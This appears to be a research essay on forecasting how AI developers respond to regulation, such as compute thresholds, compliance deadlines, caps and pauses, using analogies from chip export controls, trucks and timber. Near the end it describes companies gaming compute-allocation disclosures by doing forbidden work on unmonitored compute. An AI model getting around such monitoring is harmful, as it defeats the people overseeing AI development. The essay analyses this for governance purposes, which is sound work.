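Chinese companies also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were buying it from Samsung because they expected US restrictions, which came that December. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish how much of the memory went into stockpiles.

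ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, reported that China accounted for 8 percent of its machine sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. The Netherlands began to require licences for some of these machines that September, but ASML could still deliver certain models until the end of the year.

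A rush to buy early probably explains only part of this increase. China's share was 49 percent in both of the first two quarters of 2024, and it should have fallen if customers had mainly been moving purchases forward. ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders that it could fill because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also less advanced models that the new rules didn't cover, although Chinese buyers may have worried that later rules would.

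US officials gave very little notice because they were worried about stockpiling. The Bureau released its first rule on 7 October 2022. Some equipment controls took effect that day, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. Companies complained that they needed more time to understand the rules. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

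### French firms and American mergers

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies French labour laws that begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. This size limit is a notch, like a compute threshold, because a company that reaches it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties.

The economists used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above, as the notch would produce. They then built a model of how large each firm would have become without the laws. In the model, the regulations cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour and made the economy less productive, because able managers kept their firms small and some workers ended up at less productive companies.

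Some firms may have under-reported their headcount, which could create the same gap in the records even if no firm stayed small. Similarly, a cluster of AI models below a threshold could come from developers reporting low estimates of training compute.

American companies must tell the government about large mergers before completing them, and in 2001 an amendment raised the minimum value for most notifications to $50 million. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared mergers that no longer needed a notification with larger ones that still did. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, and the number of such mergers between competitors rose sharply. Larger mergers showed no similar change.

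Many mergers were already small enough to benefit from the change, and once regulators stopped hearing about them, companies pursued more mergers that regulators might have objected to. Developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way. A company whose model was always going to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP might test it less thoroughly because the Commission won't receive a notice about it. The model would use the same amount of compute with or without the law, so a search for bunching wouldn't detect this response.

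### Buying trucks before an emissions deadline

In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted stricter limits on pollution from heavy trucks, starting with the 2007 model year. The EPA expected the limits to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000.

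Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for a rush in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They estimated each month's expected sales from economic output, oil prices, the year and the season, then measured how actual sales differed from those estimates around the deadline.

| Period | Difference from expected sales | As a share of average monthly sales |
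|---|---|---|
| Seven months before | About 4,450 more trucks a month | 31 percent |
| Seven months after | About 5,230 fewer trucks a month | 36 percent |

The surplus was about 31,000 trucks, a little over two months of normal sales, and the later shortfall was about 37,000. The two monthly figures are too close to distinguish statistically, so the deadline seems to have changed when companies bought trucks more than how many they bought.

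The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The surplus falls to about 2,250 trucks a month with a window of five months on each side, and rises to about 7,380 with a window of six. Oil prices were also changing dramatically, and the economists had no suitable comparison group because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico soon followed.

Another problem is that the working paper dates the start of the standard to July 2007, but *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge 2007), a trade magazine article from that March, described buyers as having already moved purchases from 2007 to 2006. The paper's statistical model allows each year its own average, so it would attribute much of a rush spread over 2006 to an ordinary good year. The true surplus may have been larger than the paper estimated.

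Industry estimates are higher. Analysts cited by Smith and Lockridge put the rush at around 55,000 trucks, and NADA, which represents dealers, cites a survey-based estimate of 104,077. Dealers have an interest in emphasising how much a new standard disrupts sales, but Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar rush before an earlier deadline. They estimated that North American production of heavy trucks rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before it.

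ERM (2022) disputes the importance of these rushes. The consultancy found no effect on employment in truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. That doesn't rule out a rush in sales, since a factory can increase production for a few months with overtime.

Vieth, an industry analyst, replied in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys* that sales figures clearly show a spike before some of the deadlines, though not before the one in 2014. Trucks that met the 2014 standard got about 7.5 miles per gallon, compared with 6.2 for older ones. A truck driven 100,000 miles a year would save about 2,800 gallons, so buyers had good reason to wait. Similarly, if customers preferred AI models that met the EU's rules, developers would have little reason to release before the deadline.

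Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in standards or rewarding early compliance, which would remove the sudden price rise that makes buying early worthwhile. The EU did something similar for developers when it delayed its power to fine them by a year.

### Cutting timber before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging on land where a protected species lives. Until the species arrives, the owner can legally cut down the trees and make the land unsuitable for it. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied this in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Protecting enough forest for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

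The economists compared more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to cut plots near existing colonies, where woodpeckers were more likely to arrive, and they cut the trees younger. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to remove all the trees at once.

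Unlike the truck standard, this restriction has no fixed starting date. An owner who waits earns more as the trees grow but risks losing the right to cut them. An owner who plans only one harvest and faces no such risk does best to cut when the yearly growth rate of the timber's value falls to the interest rate, r. If there is a chance λ each year that woodpeckers arrive and end logging for good, waiting is worthwhile only while the timber's value grows faster than r + λ.

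In an invented example, timber grows in value at a rate of 2/t a year, where t is the age of the trees. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the owner should cut the trees at 50 years. A 1 percent yearly chance that woodpeckers move in lowers that to 40 years. These birds prefer pines more than 70 years old but sometimes nest in trees of 40 to 70 years, so even a small risk can lead owners to cut trees just as they become useful to the birds.

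The study compares plots facing different risks, so it can't show a dip after a deadline as the truck data do, but later evidence suggests that the response faded. In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a 2004 draft covering a longer period, Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. In 1992, the government prepared guidelines that roughly halved the amount of old forest an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995, it began to offer agreements under which owners protected their existing birds and faced no further restrictions if more arrived. Both changes reduced the benefit of cutting early, although other changes in the timber business could also have contributed to the decline.

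Large companies may have responded more than individuals did. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that industrial landowners increased their harvests in response to the risk, but other private owners did not. A 1996 guide from the home-building industry's national association told developers that the surest protection was to keep land in a condition where no protected species could live on it.

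### How closely these cases resemble AI training

| Case | Cost of compliance | Ease of adjustment | Notice | Measurement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip designs | Loss of most Chinese sales | Easy for the A800, costly for the H20 | Two weeks to a month | Exact, from published specifications | A few chipmakers |
| H20 purchases | Loss of the chip altogether | Easy, but supply was short | None officially, months of rumours | Exact | Three large buyers and many smaller ones |
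| French firms | Equal to a 2.3 percent labour tax | Easy | Standing rule | Headcount, with some room for misreporting | Thousands of firms |
| US mergers | Review, delay and possible prohibition | Easy once a deal was exempt | Weeks | Fairly exact | Thousands of firms |
| Truck purchases | $3,230 to $10,000 a truck, plus running costs | Easy | Six years | Exact | Thousands of fleets |
| Timber | $30,000 to $200,000 a colony | Easy but irreversible | No fixed date | Depends on finding birds | Many landowners |
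| AI training below a threshold | Perhaps €1 million to tens of millions | Moderate, before training starts | Three months to over a year | Within about 30 percent | A few dozen developers at most |
| AI release before a date | Up to two years of postponed duties | Hard beyond a few weeks | Three months to over a year | Exact | A few dozen developers at most |

Nvidia's redesigns most closely resemble what an AI developer could do technically to stay below a compute threshold. Both industries have a few large companies with excellent engineers and lawyers. Nvidia undermined the first export rule with a single redesigned chip, and one developer could similarly undermine an AI law with a very capable model just below its threshold.

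But Nvidia's behaviour is a poor guide to how much capability an AI developer would give up. Without the H20, Nvidia would have sold almost no advanced AI chips in China, so it was worth giving up 85 percent of the H100's performance. A developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP can still sell it in the EU by complying with the rules. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, a developer facing a cost of $20 million would give up at most about 37 percent of its planned compute. A law that banned models above a threshold would give developers a much stronger reason to behave as Nvidia did.

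The costs in the French case are more realistic, because companies can cross the threshold and pay for it. But a French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades, while a leading AI developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year will soon want a model far above the threshold. The French result applies best to developers that grow slowly or build small models for a particular market. Any bunching among these developers would be much harder to detect than bunching among French firms.

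Truck purchases are the most misleading guide to release dates, although they show the clearest rise and dip. A fleet that buys a $100,000 truck early can use it for many years. At 6 percent interest, buying early costs $500 a month, so it is worth buying up to 14 months ahead to avoid a $7,000 surcharge, ignoring any value left in the truck being replaced. Even at the EPA's lower estimate, it would be worth buying six months ahead.

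An AI developer can't store a finished model for a year and expect it to sell as well, because competitors release better ones within months. The developer also has to finish a model before releasing it, whereas a fleet orders trucks that already exist. In the earlier example, it was worth rushing a release by at most five weeks. Applying the truck industry's seven months to AI releases would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect.

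A large pretraining run is more like a truck, because the EU's lifecycle rule may extend the original model's legacy status to later versions. The first product may soon be obsolete, but the pretrained model it was built on could remain useful. If developers expect other countries to copy this rule, they have a reason to start their next large run early, even if the first version they release is unimpressive.

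H20 purchases are a better guide to how developers would respond to a law restricting their access to compute. Chips are easy to store and remain useful for several years, so a planned limit on chip sales or large training runs could lead developers to rush to buy chips long before the limit affected any model. Shortages would hold down purchases, as they did in 2025, and the developers with the most money and the best relationships with suppliers would probably get most of the chips.

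Landowners' behaviour is relevant when developers expect a law but don't know its date. Uncertainty about whether the EU would postpone its rules gave developers a reason not to hurry. A company that has no current duties but fears new ones at any time does have a reason to hurry, if an early release would exempt its model. However, a developer can often fix the mistakes of a rushed release in the next version, while an old pine forest takes decades to replace.

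These cases probably also overstate how often companies respond, because economists tend to study rules where they expect to find a response. For example, the truck buyers who rushed to buy before the 2007 deadline have attracted more attention than those who saw no reason to buy before the 2014 deadline.

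## How a forecast can include these responses

A forecast that leaves out developers' responses may count models as above a threshold when developers will keep them below it. It may also give too late a date for a capability if companies hurry to release models before a deadline. Two forecasts from 2025 count the models above each compute threshold without allowing for any response.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

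*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
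| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning begin with all the compute that companies use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40 percent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern they found in data for 2017 to 2023:

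A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest training run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k has stayed close to 1. If k is exactly 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90 percent of the compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller use 9 percent. The smaller group uses a tenth as much compute in total, but each model in it also uses a tenth as much, so the two groups contain about the same number of models.

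The count depends heavily on the share of the year's compute that goes into the largest run. In one of Kumar and Manning's examples, there is room for 224 models if the largest run takes 5 percent of the compute, but only 20 if it takes half. They ran 1,000 simulations, varying this share, the growth rate and k.

They also checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent interval. This was a fairly easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

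The forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP has done well so far. Epoch AI found 33 such models by about mid-2025, which falls between the forecast's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. But Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 in April, so this comparison tests only a few months of their forecast.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks less secure. Epoch's list had only two models above that line, and the count would have to reach 12 by the end of 2026 to fall within the forecast's interval. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. Nobody has published a full count for 2026. If the count turns out to be below 12, more efficient training would be a more likely reason than threshold gaming.

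Kumar and Manning mention strategic behaviour only as a caveat. They note that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which would make their forecast too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) states that it doesn't account for the effect of regulation. It bases its forecast on chip performance, the length of training and investment in the largest run, and its scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027.

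Adding threshold gaming would change these counts only modestly. Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028 imply 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If those models are evenly spread on a log scale, about 17 are within 1.59 times the lower threshold, the range in which a $20 million compliance cost would make a smaller run worthwhile. If all their developers trained below the threshold instead, the number of models above it would fall from 165 to 148. If 30 percent did, it would fall to 160. The assumed growth rate has a larger effect. Kumar and Manning gave a quarter of the weight to the fast growth of 2017 to 2023 and the rest to a slower forecast. Equal weights would have raised the median to 195.

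A threshold could also rise with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it is forecast to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A developer couldn't stay just below this threshold by training at the same scale, because the threshold would keep rising. But a company slightly above it could wait for a rival to train a larger model, which would raise the threshold and free the company from the duties.

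### Limits and overhang

The AI Futures Project has studied much stronger measures than today's laws. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use less of their compute to make AI more capable and more of it to serve customers and do safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for capability work.

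Such a limit can create an overhang, meaning unused capacity or knowledge that allows a fast jump once the limit ends. Under a perplexity limit like Pachocki's, companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they couldn't fully use. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. Under a cap on research compute, a company could later move its chips back to research. If companies had to wait before using finished models, they would accumulate capable models.

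Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the extra time it provided. Progress may also not jump at all if the limit is permanent or companies lift it gradually.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what a company does after a pause. It either catches up to where it would have been or resumes at its old rate, so that the whole delay remains. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. A forecast can represent this, along with any rush before the pause, as

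lasting delay = (1 − h) × (t − a)

where t is the length of the pause in months, a is the progress that companies gain by rushing beforehand, also in months, and h is the share of the remaining gap that they later close. Suppose a pause lasts six months, companies gain two months by rushing, and they later close half the gap. The lasting delay is then two months. If the pause had come without warning, it would have been three.

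The length of notice therefore matters. Suppose a company like Larsen and Dean's example raised the share of its compute used for capability work from 64 to 80 percent as soon as it heard about a cap. It would fit in the equivalent of an extra week and a half of capability work with six weeks' notice, or an extra 13 weeks with a year's notice. Both figures are somewhat high, because more compute doesn't bring a proportional gain in capability.

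*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up, which would leave companies little time to rush. Its options include a temporary pause, a limit on assessed risk, and minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In one version, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work that it publishes. This would leave at most 5 percent for private research, so companies would be very tempted to classify research as something else.

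Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company might respond by declaring a model finished as soon as possible to start the nine-month wait. If it could then keep improving the model without restarting the wait, the rule would have the same weakness as the EU's treatment of later versions of legacy models.

### From a rule to a change in the forecast

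A forecaster can include developers' responses in six steps:

1. List what triggers each rule, which companies it covers, and when lawmakers announced it, when it applies and when the regulator can fine. Include any transition period for older models and any power to cover models below the threshold.
2. Estimate the share of developers who have a run planned slightly above the threshold or a release planned soon after the date. For a company whose yearly flagship grows fivefold each time, the chance of such a run was about 29 percent in the earlier model.
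3. Estimate how many of those developers will respond, and how far they will shrink a run or advance a release. The cost formulas for run size and release timing give an upper limit, because some companies won't notice the incentive or can't change their plans.
4. Set the chance that lawmakers postpone or cancel the rule, and decide whether companies would find out before or after they had rushed.
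5. Convert smaller runs and earlier releases into changes in capability and in the date when a capability arrives.
6. Estimate how much testing time companies gain or lose.

For the fifth step, suppose a developer cuts its training compute by a factor of r, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. The developer needs

12 × log(r) / log(g) months

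to reach the capability it gave up without using more compute. If it cuts a run from 1.59 times the threshold to the threshold, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, this takes 3.1 months. At the older estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, it takes 6.1 months.

That is the delay for one developer, and the delay at the frontier may be much shorter. If the leading company falls three months behind its plans but a rival was only a month behind it, the frontier is delayed by one month. If the developer that shrank its model was far behind the leaders, the frontier isn't delayed.

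### Coverage, capability and risk

Suppose ten developers are each about to cross the EU's 10^25 threshold. If 29 percent have a run in the range where shrinking is worthwhile, and 30 percent of those shrink it, the number of covered models falls by about one and the frontier does not change. A typical run in that range is 1.26 times the threshold, so shrinking it sets the developer back about a month and a half at the faster rate of algorithmic progress.

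The effect on risk depends on what the developer does next. A slightly weaker model is a little less dangerous, but a developer with no duty to test it may miss a serious problem. A forecaster should therefore estimate coverage, capability and risk separately.

| Response | Models counted as covered | Capability growth | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts a weaker model below the line | Fewer | Slower at that company | Lower from the weaker model, higher if it does less testing |
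| Developer reaches the same capability with less compute | Fewer | Unchanged | Higher if it does less testing |
| Developer rushes a release to beat the date | Fewer until the transition ends | Earlier release, perhaps with no lasting gain | Higher if it cuts testing |
| Developer complies and tests for longer | Unchanged | Later release | Lower |

Coverage can also fall even if no developer is trying to stay below the threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish said that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A forecaster who took a low count of models above 10^26 FLOP as a sign of slower progress would be seriously mistaken.

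### An illustrative example

Suppose a new rule has a 50 percent chance of delaying the next major advance by three months. Its announcement also has a 30 percent chance of causing a rush that brings the advance forward by one month. These figures are invented. The net expected delay is

0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.2 months

Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that, after companies have rushed, lawmakers postpone the rule long enough that it no longer delays this advance. The rush has still happened, so the expected delay falls to 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.6 months. If the chance of postponement is above 80 percent, the rule speeds up development on average.

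But companies that expect a postponement will probably rush less. In the earlier model of release timing, the longest worthwhile rush is proportional to the square root of the probability that the date holds. The last column shortens the one-month rush in the same proportion.

| Chance of postponement | Net delay if it surprises companies | Net delay if companies expect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
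| 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | −0.15 | 0.05 |

If companies know how likely postponement is, the rule speeds up development only when that chance is above 96 percent. A rule is therefore most likely to backfire when lawmakers sound determined and then postpone it.

The average of 0.6 months also combines very different outcomes. If a surprise postponement has a 40 percent chance and the rush doesn't depend on the later delay, there is a 49 percent chance that nothing changes, a 30 percent chance of a delay of two or three months, and a 21 percent chance that the advance comes a month early. A forecast should give these probabilities as well as the average.

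A forecast needs a separate estimate of lost testing time. If companies take half of the one-month rush from testing, they test their models for about two weeks less before release. Postponing the deadline later doesn't restore that testing, because the models are already on sale.

The example assumes that a rush speeds up the underlying research. If companies only release finished models sooner, customers get those models a month earlier, but the next generation may not arrive any sooner.

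### Why it matters whether companies respond together

The example also treats the whole industry as one developer. Suppose instead that four equally advanced companies each have a 50 percent chance of a three-month delay and a 30 percent chance of a one-month rush, with no postponement. The advance arrives when the first company reaches it. If all four respond in the same way, the expected delay is still 1.2 months.

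If the four companies respond independently, the advance arrives about ten days earlier than it would have without the rule. There is a 48 percent chance that at least one company rushes and has no delay afterwards, and a 6 percent chance that the rule delays all four.

Companies' responses are probably correlated, because they read the same guidelines, face the same dates, compete for the same chips and watch one another's launches. But their incentives differ, so a forecast could group companies with similar incentives and let the groups respond differently.

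Correlation also makes past data less informative. If every pair of releases has a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 20 releases gives an estimate of the average only about as precise as one from four independent releases.

### Choosing starting estimates

Responses in other industries can give a forecaster a prior, which is an estimate made before looking at the direct evidence. They are more useful for working out which conditions produce a response than for predicting its size. A forecaster shouldn't copy the size from those industries, because AI models lose value much faster than trucks do. The cost formulas are a better guide to how large the response will be.

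The ranges below are rough judgements for developers whose training run is close enough to the compute threshold, or whose release is close enough to the compliance date, to make a response worthwhile.

| Type of rule | Most relevant cases | Chance that a developer responds | Plausible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reporting duties | Pakistani taxpayers, French firms | 5 to 15% | A run up to 10% smaller, or a release a few days earlier |
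| Testing and security duties backed by fines | French firms | 15 to 40% | A run up to 37% smaller, or a release up to five weeks earlier |
| A cap or pause | Nvidia's redesigned chips, H20 purchases | 60 to 90% | Months of early chip purchases and training |

The first two ranges are close to the response in Pakistan, where about 10 to 50 percent, depending on the group, of the taxpayers who would have gained by earning less did so. The range for a cap is much higher because a company can't pay to comply and carry on as before.

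Finding no bunching should lower these estimates only slightly. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance that half of the developers near a threshold have cut their runs. Even with exact compute figures for 30 models, the test described earlier would miss such a response 82 percent of the time. If nobody had responded, it would find nothing 95 percent of the time. Finding nothing therefore lowers the estimate from 30 percent to 27 percent. A 30 percent estimate that every developer near the threshold responded would fall to 16 percent. Outside estimates of compute are far from exact, so the actual reductions are smaller.

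Release dates are evidence against a large rush to release before the deadline, but they barely change the chance of a small one. Eleven releases came before the legal dates and nine came after. That split is about six times as likely if developers moved no releases as if they moved half of the later releases ahead of the legal dates. It is almost exactly as likely if they moved one in five as if they moved none.

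A forecaster can start estimating the chance of postponement from six dates in recent AI laws. Lawmakers kept the dates for the EU's general-purpose duties, California's law and South Korea's law. The EU's power to fine providers of general-purpose models also began on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's high-risk rules and New York's law were postponed. Two postponements in six is 33 percent, and a common correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary postponed date and one imaginary kept date, raises this to 38 percent.

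That figure needs adjusting for each rule. It is probably too high for the EU's remaining deadline for general-purpose models, in August 2027, because the EU has already kept two dates for those models despite pressure. A US rule made by executive order could also be cancelled, as Executive Order 14110 was.

### Is the effect too small to model?

A month or two of regulatory delay may seem pointless to include in a forecast, because uncertainty about technical progress is so much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly forecasts can move. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group's forecasters, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of new evidence about how much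 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

Forecasts of computing capacity are just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time companies need to plan and build a cluster. Current trends would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

For light reporting duties, the objection is right. Suppose the standard deviation of a forecast is 12 months because of technical uncertainty alone. The illustrative rule, before any postponement, has a standard deviation of 1.6 months. If the two are independent, the total is

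√(12² + 1.6²) ≈ 12.1 months

A rule that only requires reports would have a smaller effect than that, so a forecaster can leave it out of an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

The objection is much weaker when a forecaster wants to know what a law will change. The forecaster can compare the same technical scenario with and without the law, which cancels out most of the technical uncertainty. An expected delay of 1.2 months could then be the law's whole effect, and a surprise postponement could halve that delay. Small changes can also matter for safety. Losing two weeks from a six-week testing schedule removes a third of the testing time, however uncertain the long-term forecast is.

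A forecast that ignores these responses will be badly wrong about a cap or pause that governments announce well in advance. In the earlier example, a forecaster who ignored the rush and the overhang would predict a six-month delay from a six-month pause, but the lasting delay was two months. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them to judge a proposed pause would need to add the slowdown, the rush before it and the catch-up afterwards.

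A compute limit may also hold back fewer companies than its designers expect. In a comment on backslashN's post about Anthropic's disclosure, the user 2001zhaozhao argued that if training a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, secret projects are easier and a pause can't last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

### Evidence that should move the estimate

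| What a forecaster might see | How to change the estimate |
|---|---|
| A company cuts a planned run soon after legal advice about a threshold | Raise the chance of threshold gaming sharply |
| EU figures show many models at 2 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP but few between 1 and 1.6 × 10^25 | Raise the chance of threshold gaming |
| The largest training runs stop growing, or grow much more slowly | Raise it, because developers stay near a line for longer |
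| The Commission designates several models below the line | Lower it, because staying below saves less |
| New methods recover most of the capability lost in a smaller run | Raise it, but lower the expected loss of capability |
| The EU imposes a large fine on a model provider | Raise the chances of gaming and of rushing before later dates |
| Releases rise before a date and dip afterwards, compared with earlier years | Raise the chance of a rush |
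| The time between final data collection and release shrinks before a date | Raise the expected loss of testing time |
| Chip orders or rental prices jump after the announcement of a cap | Raise the expected rush and lower the net delay |
| Lawmakers formally propose a postponement | Lower the expected delay, and lower the expected rush if companies haven't yet acted |

Regular data on companies' compute use would be especially helpful for forecasting their responses to a cap. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the full version of their proposal, suggests audited disclosures every two weeks. If the share of compute used for capability work jumped between a cap's announcement and its start, a forecaster should expect a larger rush before the cap takes effect. If the share fell during that period, companies might be preparing to comply.

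Companies could also game these disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Dean and Larsen also worry that companies could classify capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies have a strong motive to mislead.

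Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's compute allocation and says the company would expect these figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. A series of snapshots that began before a law was announced could reveal a rush to release models before the compliance date, which a single snapshot can't do.

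Companies also delay training for reasons unrelated to any law. Nesov's comment mentions that Anthropic has put off a large pretraining run until January 2027, and links to a list of the company's voluntary steps towards slowing AI development, written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. New York's law takes effect that month, so a forecaster who looked only at the dates might wrongly attribute the delay to the law.
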